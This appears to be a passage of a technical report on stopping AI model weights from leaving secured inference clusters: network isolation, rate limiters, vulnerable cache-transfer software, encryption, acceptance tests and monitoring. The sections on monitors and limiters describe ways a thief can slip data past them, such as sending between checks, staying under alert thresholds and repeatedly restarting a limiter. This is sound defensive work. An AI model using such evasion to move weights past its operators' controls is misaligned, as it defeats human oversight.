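
### A fabric with no physical way out

The simplest control is to connect the back-end fabric's switches only to machines in the zone, with no link to a router or another building. Software then can't send data out through them. An inspector can confirm the wiring by following the cables.

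InfiniBand makes the separation easier because its traffic needs a gateway to reach an Ethernet network. RDMA over Ethernet is easier to connect to other networks by accident. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) explains that RoCEv2, the current version of RDMA over Ethernet, runs over UDP and IP, the protocols of ordinary networks. A router attached to a RoCEv2 fabric can therefore forward RDMA traffic to other sites.

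Each GPU server usually has a front-end port in addition to its fabric links, so isolating the fabric doesn't isolate the server. An intruder can collect the weights over the fabric and send them out through the front-end port. The front-end ports therefore have to connect to a switch inside the zone, and the switch's only route out of the zone has to pass through the rate limiter.

Loading weights into the zone also takes far more bandwidth than sending answers out. A one-way fiber link, with a transmitter outside the zone and only a receiver inside, can carry the weights without creating a fast path out. The link can't use TCP or ordinary RDMA reads because both need replies, so the operator has to use a protocol that tolerates data loss without replies.

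### Partition keys and switch rules

When zone machines share switches with other machines, the operator has to separate the two groups by configuration. On InfiniBand, a central program called the subnet manager gives each port a list of *partition keys*. Every packet carries a key, and the receiving card drops packets whose key isn't on its list. Switches can make the same check if the operator enables it. Members of a partition can be full or limited, and two limited members can't exchange packets.

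A partition key is a 16-bit label sent unencrypted, so the protection depends on who can change the lists. Anyone who controls the subnet manager can add an outside machine to the zone's partition. The subnet manager may run on an ordinary server attached to the fabric, where an intruder could reach it. It is safer to run it on a dedicated machine or a switch, under separate administrators, and to set a management key so that other machines can't reconfigure the ports.

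Linux can also restrict which programs use a partition key, as Wang and colleagues mention. This helps separate programs on an uncompromised server but doesn't protect against someone who controls the operating system, so checks at the switch are more useful for enforcing the boundary.

Isambard-AI uses HPE's Slingshot network, which has a similar system. The network card labels each packet with a number, and when enforcement is on, the switch delivers the packet only within the matching group. Software on each server controls which numbers a program may use. Watson and colleagues tie that permission to a setting outside the container, so a program inside the container can't alter it. An intruder with administrator rights on the server might still be able to alter it, so a reviewer should ask whether the switch port limits which numbers it accepts.

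On Ethernet, the operator writes access rules into the switches. The rules should list the pairs of ports or addresses that may communicate and block everything else. A rule that blocks only the standard RoCEv2 port would miss the same data sent over TCP. Network automation often rewrites these rules when a machine joins a cluster, so anyone who controls the automation can change the boundary.

### Network cards with their own processors

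Some network cards, called SmartNICs or data processing units (DPUs), have their own processor, memory and operating system. Cloud companies use such devices, including Amazon's Nitro and AMD's Pensando, to move privileged functions off the server's main processor, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Remote Direct Memory Introspection*.

Such a card can enforce a list of permitted destinations and count the bytes sent to each one. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* suggests that its design could allow finer control using NVIDIA's BlueField-3, with access keys that expire quickly and separate protection domains for each customer. Sarbakysh and Moskvin cite a 2026 prototype by Amodo that uses DPUs to limit the bandwidth of individual server trays.

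On the fabric, a defender can use the destination list but not a tight cap, since a busy prefill server has to send gigabytes per second. The list works only if the server can't change the card's software or settings. The card also needs its own management connection, which adds another link to the inventory. The card's counters don't measure traffic on direct accelerator links or shared-memory cables.

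### The limiter on the remaining exit

All traffic that leaves the zone should pass through one device that enforces the cap. Most rate limiters allow short bursts above the long-term rate. In the common *token bucket* design, permission to send builds up at a steady rate r until it reaches a maximum b. The most data that can leave in any period T is then

bytes sent ≤ b + r × T.

For the small MiniMax-M2.5 fleet, r is 331,000 bytes per second, or 28.6 gigabytes per day. A burst allowance of 100 megabytes adds only 0.35% to the daily total. But if the device refills the bucket at every restart, someone who can make it restart repeatedly can get more data out.

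The limiter has to count whole packets, because a thief can hide data in the headers. It also has to cap the total traffic from all machines, and block traffic when it fails. Administrators should manage it from a network that the zone's machines can't reach.

A slow cable still limits the transfer rate if the limiter fails open. A 10 Mbps Ethernet link carries at most 1.25 megabytes per second in each direction, about four times the cap. At that rate, copying MiniMax-M2.5's weights would take two days, or six hours with 8-fold compression. Over a 400 Gbps cable, it would take less than five seconds.

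### Where boundaries usually leak

| Leak | How it arises | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Machine on both networks | A server has fabric cards and an ordinary network port | The ordinary port leads somewhere other than the limiter |
| Storage gateway | A cache store copies blocks to shared disks | Machines outside the zone can open the same files |
| Management port | A server's built-in management controller has its own cable | The switch lists a port that the inventory omits |
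| Shared cloud fabric | Other customers use the same switches | The provider can't show which machines may communicate |
| New cache connector | Engineers add a store or transfer library for speed | New listening ports, new destinations and a jump in traffic |
| Fallback to TCP | RDMA fails and caches move to the ordinary network | Log warnings, slow answers and heavy front-end traffic |

Management ports are easy to forget because the serving software never uses them. The controller behind each port is a small computer that runs even when the server is off. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's monitor covered only the main network card and the connections inside each server. They say a complete monitor would also have to cover every other physical network card and the management networks.

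In a public cloud, the customer can't inspect the switches and needs evidence from the provider. Having many interfaces adds to the work, because unused interfaces need the same rules as the others. One type of Amazon server has 32 fast network interfaces with a total of 3,200 Gbps, while the setup that NVIDIA tested uses four per worker.

NVIDIA's serving software can fall back from RDMA to TCP without stopping the service. It logs a warning when this happens, and NVIDIA lists waits of more than ten seconds for the first token as another sign. If the TCP route between prefill and decode machines runs through the limiter, the service will almost stop, and engineers may respond by raising the limiter's cap. A runbook should include the instruction to repair RDMA and leave the cap unchanged.

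### Flaws in the transfer software

The programs that move caches and weights can give an intruder a way in. Besides transferring this data, they exchange small control messages that specify, for example, which memory to read or when to free it. Several read these messages with *pickle*, Python's format for storing objects. Loading a pickle from an untrusted sender can run code that the sender chose. In many cases the programs also accepted messages without authentication.

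vLLM had two such flaws in its Mooncake integration within six weeks. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-63* (2025) records one that the developers fixed in version 0.8.0. The GitHub Advisory Database's *vLLM Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Mooncake Integration* (2025) covers the next, with the maximum severity score of 10. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-32444* (2025), the affected versions accepted connections on every network interface of the machine, and version 0.8.5 fixed the problem. Services that didn't use Mooncake were safe.

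A server on two networks is especially exposed when software listens on every interface, because a port meant for the fabric also opens on the front-end network. The GitHub Advisory Database's *Data exposure via ZeroMQ on multi-node vLLM deployment* (2025) describes this mistake in a socket that vLLM uses to coordinate servers. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* (2026) describes another flaw, in vLLM's own cache transfer, and says the fix restricts the socket to the private interface the operator configured. Red Hat's *RHSB-2025-001 vLLM Distributed KV cache features* (2025) warns that vLLM's communication between servers is insecure by default and that only an isolated network can protect it.

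SGLang's most relevant flaw lets anyone who can reach the service obtain all of a model's weights if the operator has set no API keys. The CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software vulnerabilities, reported in July 2026 that SGLang's functions for broadcasting weights to other machines make this possible. With an enforced cap of 331,000 bytes per second, sending MiniMax-M2.5 to a machine outside the zone this way would still take eight days.

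Two weeks earlier, the CERT Coordination Center's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) described an unauthenticated socket in the part of SGLang that backs up experts. The CERT Coordination Center also lists a flaw in SGLang's disaggregation module. *LightLLM RCE* (2026) reports a similar flaw in LightLLM's link between prefill and decode, and vuln.today lists a critical one in LMCache's distributed mode.

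| Software | Affected part | Disclosed | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Mooncake integration | March 2025 | Version 0.8.0 |
| vLLM | Mooncake integration | April 2025 | Version 0.8.5 |
| vLLM | Its own cache transfer | May 2025 | Socket restricted to the private interface |
| LightLLM | Prefill–decode link | February 2026 | Flaw affects versions up to 1.1.0 |
| SGLang | Disaggregation module | 2026 | Version 0.5.10 |
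| SGLang | Expert backup | July 2026 | None at disclosure |
| SGLang | Weight broadcast | July 2026 | None at disclosure |
| LMDeploy | Prefill–decode connector | August 2026 | Version 0.16.0 |
| LMCache | Distributed mode | October 2026 | Patch available |

LMDeploy's flaw shows why a destination list is useful. VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* (2026) explains that the software let an incoming request specify which machine the server connected to. *CVE-2026-76850* adds that the server required no authentication unless the operator had set API keys. A switch rule blocking connections to machines outside the zone would have kept the server from contacting an attacker's machine there.

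Operators should turn off unused functions, bind each socket to the fabric interface and require keys even inside the zone. They also need a fast way to test and sign updates, because an enclave that accepts only approved software could otherwise run a vulnerable version for months.

### What encryption adds

RDMA has no built-in encryption, though *The Computer System Trail* (2026) notes that many RDMA cards can encrypt in hardware, for example with Google's PSP protocol. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* explores encrypting on programmable switches instead. Encrypting on the card also protects the cable between the server and the switch, which data must cross before the switch can encrypt it.

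Fabric encryption protects against someone who taps a cable or a switch. Like encryption between sites, it doesn't stop an intruder who controls a server at either end. The switch counters still work, because they need only packet sizes and destinations.

Confidential computing defends against an intruder on the server. The hardware creates a protected environment whose memory even the operating system can't read. It also produces a signed statement, called an attestation, of which code is running. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes two ways to extend this protection to an accelerator that supports confidential computing. The accelerator can hold the decryption key, so the server only passes along data it can't read. Or a protected environment on the main processor can decrypt the data and encrypt it again for the accelerator, in which case the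 defender has to trust both chips.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the links between accelerators out of scope, but a service that splits prefill and decode depends on them. NVIDIA says its Blackwell accelerators can encrypt NVLink traffic, but caches sent between servers over RDMA need separate protection.

The SL5 draft sets stricter requirements in its control SC-8(1), under which accelerators in a Weight Enclave must encrypt in hardware everything they send over chip-to-chip links, including NVLink and custom fabrics. Data must also stay encrypted whenever the server could access it. The accelerator must therefore block the server from the accelerator's memory before decrypting incoming data, and encrypt the results before restoring access.

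Current hardware doesn't meet all of these requirements. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Blackwell relies on a protected environment on the main processor to isolate its memory and verify code, while their draft calls for the accelerator to control both. Vendors also exclude physical attacks from the threats they claim their products resist. No current product prevents an intruder from combining permitted operations to leak data. The draft suggests that firmware could check the order of operations, or that accelerators could run only large, pre-verified blocks of code.

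If these protections worked as intended, an intruder who controlled a server would see only encrypted weights. If they failed, the output limit would still help. Under the draft, operators would test a sample of new accelerators before accepting them, to confirm that the server can't read protected memory, that attestations are valid and that the chips reject unsigned firmware.

### An acceptance test

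The test below uses the small MiniMax-M2.5 fleet, whose zone contains four GPU servers, a cache store and a router. The testers should have administrator rights on the servers, since an intruder may have them too.

1. *Compare the inventory with the switches.* Export each switch's list of connected ports, known addresses, partitions and routes, and compare it with the link inventory. If each GPU server has eight fabric cards, a front-end port and a management port, the four servers alone have 40 ports. Someone also has to inspect the racks for memory cables, direct accelerator links and wireless devices that the switches can't list. The test fails if anyone finds a live link that nobody can explain.

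2. *Try to reach outside addresses from inside.* Place a test machine outside the boundary and try to contact it from every interface of every zone machine, over TCP, UDP and RDMA, with the host firewalls off. Then try to open connections and RDMA reads from outside as well. Only the approved route through the gateway should work. Testers should first confirm that the test machine answers an approved sender, or a broken test could look like a successful block.

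3. *Send dummy bulk data through the exit.* Take the service offline and send one gigabyte of random bytes to the test machine. At the cap, it should take about 50 minutes. Repeat this with several servers sending at once, to check that the cap applies to their total, and with a protocol that doesn't slow down when packets get lost. Measure the rate at the receiver. Restart the limiter during one run and confirm that nothing gets through while it is down. The security staff shouldn't know the time of the test, so that it also shows whether they notice.

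4. *Compare cache traffic with prompt tokens.* Send a known set of prompts and check whether the fabric's counters rise by the expected amount.

The expected cache traffic is

bytes = (prompt tokens − tokens already cached at the destination) × bytes per token.

For Llama-3.1-70B, at 327,680 bytes per token, 100 new prompts of 32,768 tokens should produce 1.07 terabytes of traffic. Packet headers add one or two percent if the packets are large. InfiniBand's data counters count units of four bytes, so they should rise by about 270 billion. For a model that spans several servers, the tester has to add the expert traffic. Hybrid models also send a fixed-size state with each prompt.

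A much lower reading suggests that caches are being sent over a route missing from the inventory, such as a direct accelerator link or the front-end network. A much higher reading suggests an unlisted transfer, such as a second copy going to a cache store.

This comparison can't rule out theft on a busy service. If the prefill machines process 100 million new tokens in an hour, their caches come to 33 terabytes. The model's 140 gigabytes of weights are 0.4% of that, or 0.05% if the weights are compressed 8-fold, which is well within the uncertainty from headers and repeated packets. The comparison is a good check of the map, but the exit still needs its hard cap.

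### Why the monitor has to keep totals

Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype shows how a monitor can miss a transfer at the exit. The monitor checked the transfer rate every 15 seconds and raised an alert only if the rate exceeded one megabyte per second at that moment, so a sender who transmitted only between checks would never trigger it. The prototype's 100 Gbps link could carry up to 188 gigabytes in one interval. MiniMax-M2.5 takes up 28.6 gigabytes with 8-fold compression and would need only 2.3 seconds to transfer.

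They therefore added an alert for more than two gigabytes sent in an hour. Switches keep running byte counts, so the difference between two readings includes everything sent in between. Even so, the alert comes after the data has left, which could be too late on an uncapped link. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that a hard limit of one megabyte per second works no matter how rarely the monitor takes readings.

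An hourly total isn't enough either. A thief who sent just under two gigabytes every hour could copy the compressed weights in about 14 hours. The defender also needs daily and monthly totals, and should compare them with the number of answer tokens the service produced.

Comparing daily totals with real demand can catch a thief who stays below the cap. At the rate Lambda measured, the fleet's two decode servers would send about 1.2 gigabytes of text per day, while the cap allows 28.6. If the defender investigates any day above two gigabytes, a thief who wants to avoid attention can copy only about 0.8 gigabytes per day, so copying the compressed weights would take more than five weeks.

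The readings should come from the switch or the limiter. Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran their monitor on the servers it was measuring, and they call it trivially easy to fake.

### When to repeat the test

The NIST control that the SL5 draft builds on requires regular exfiltration tests but lets each organization choose how often to run them. Software can compare the switch tables with the inventory every day, because one changed rule can connect a new machine to the zone. The full test should follow any change to the cabling, switch software, limiter, cache store or transfer library, and any incident in which someone may have gained administrator rights. Repeating it every few months would also catch unreported changes.

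The operator needs to recalculate the cap when the model changes, even if the machines stay the same. If the operator replaced MiniMax-M2.5 with a 100-gigabyte model and kept the old cap, a thief who compressed the weights 8-fold could copy them in ten and a half hours, less than half of the 24 hours the defender had planned for.
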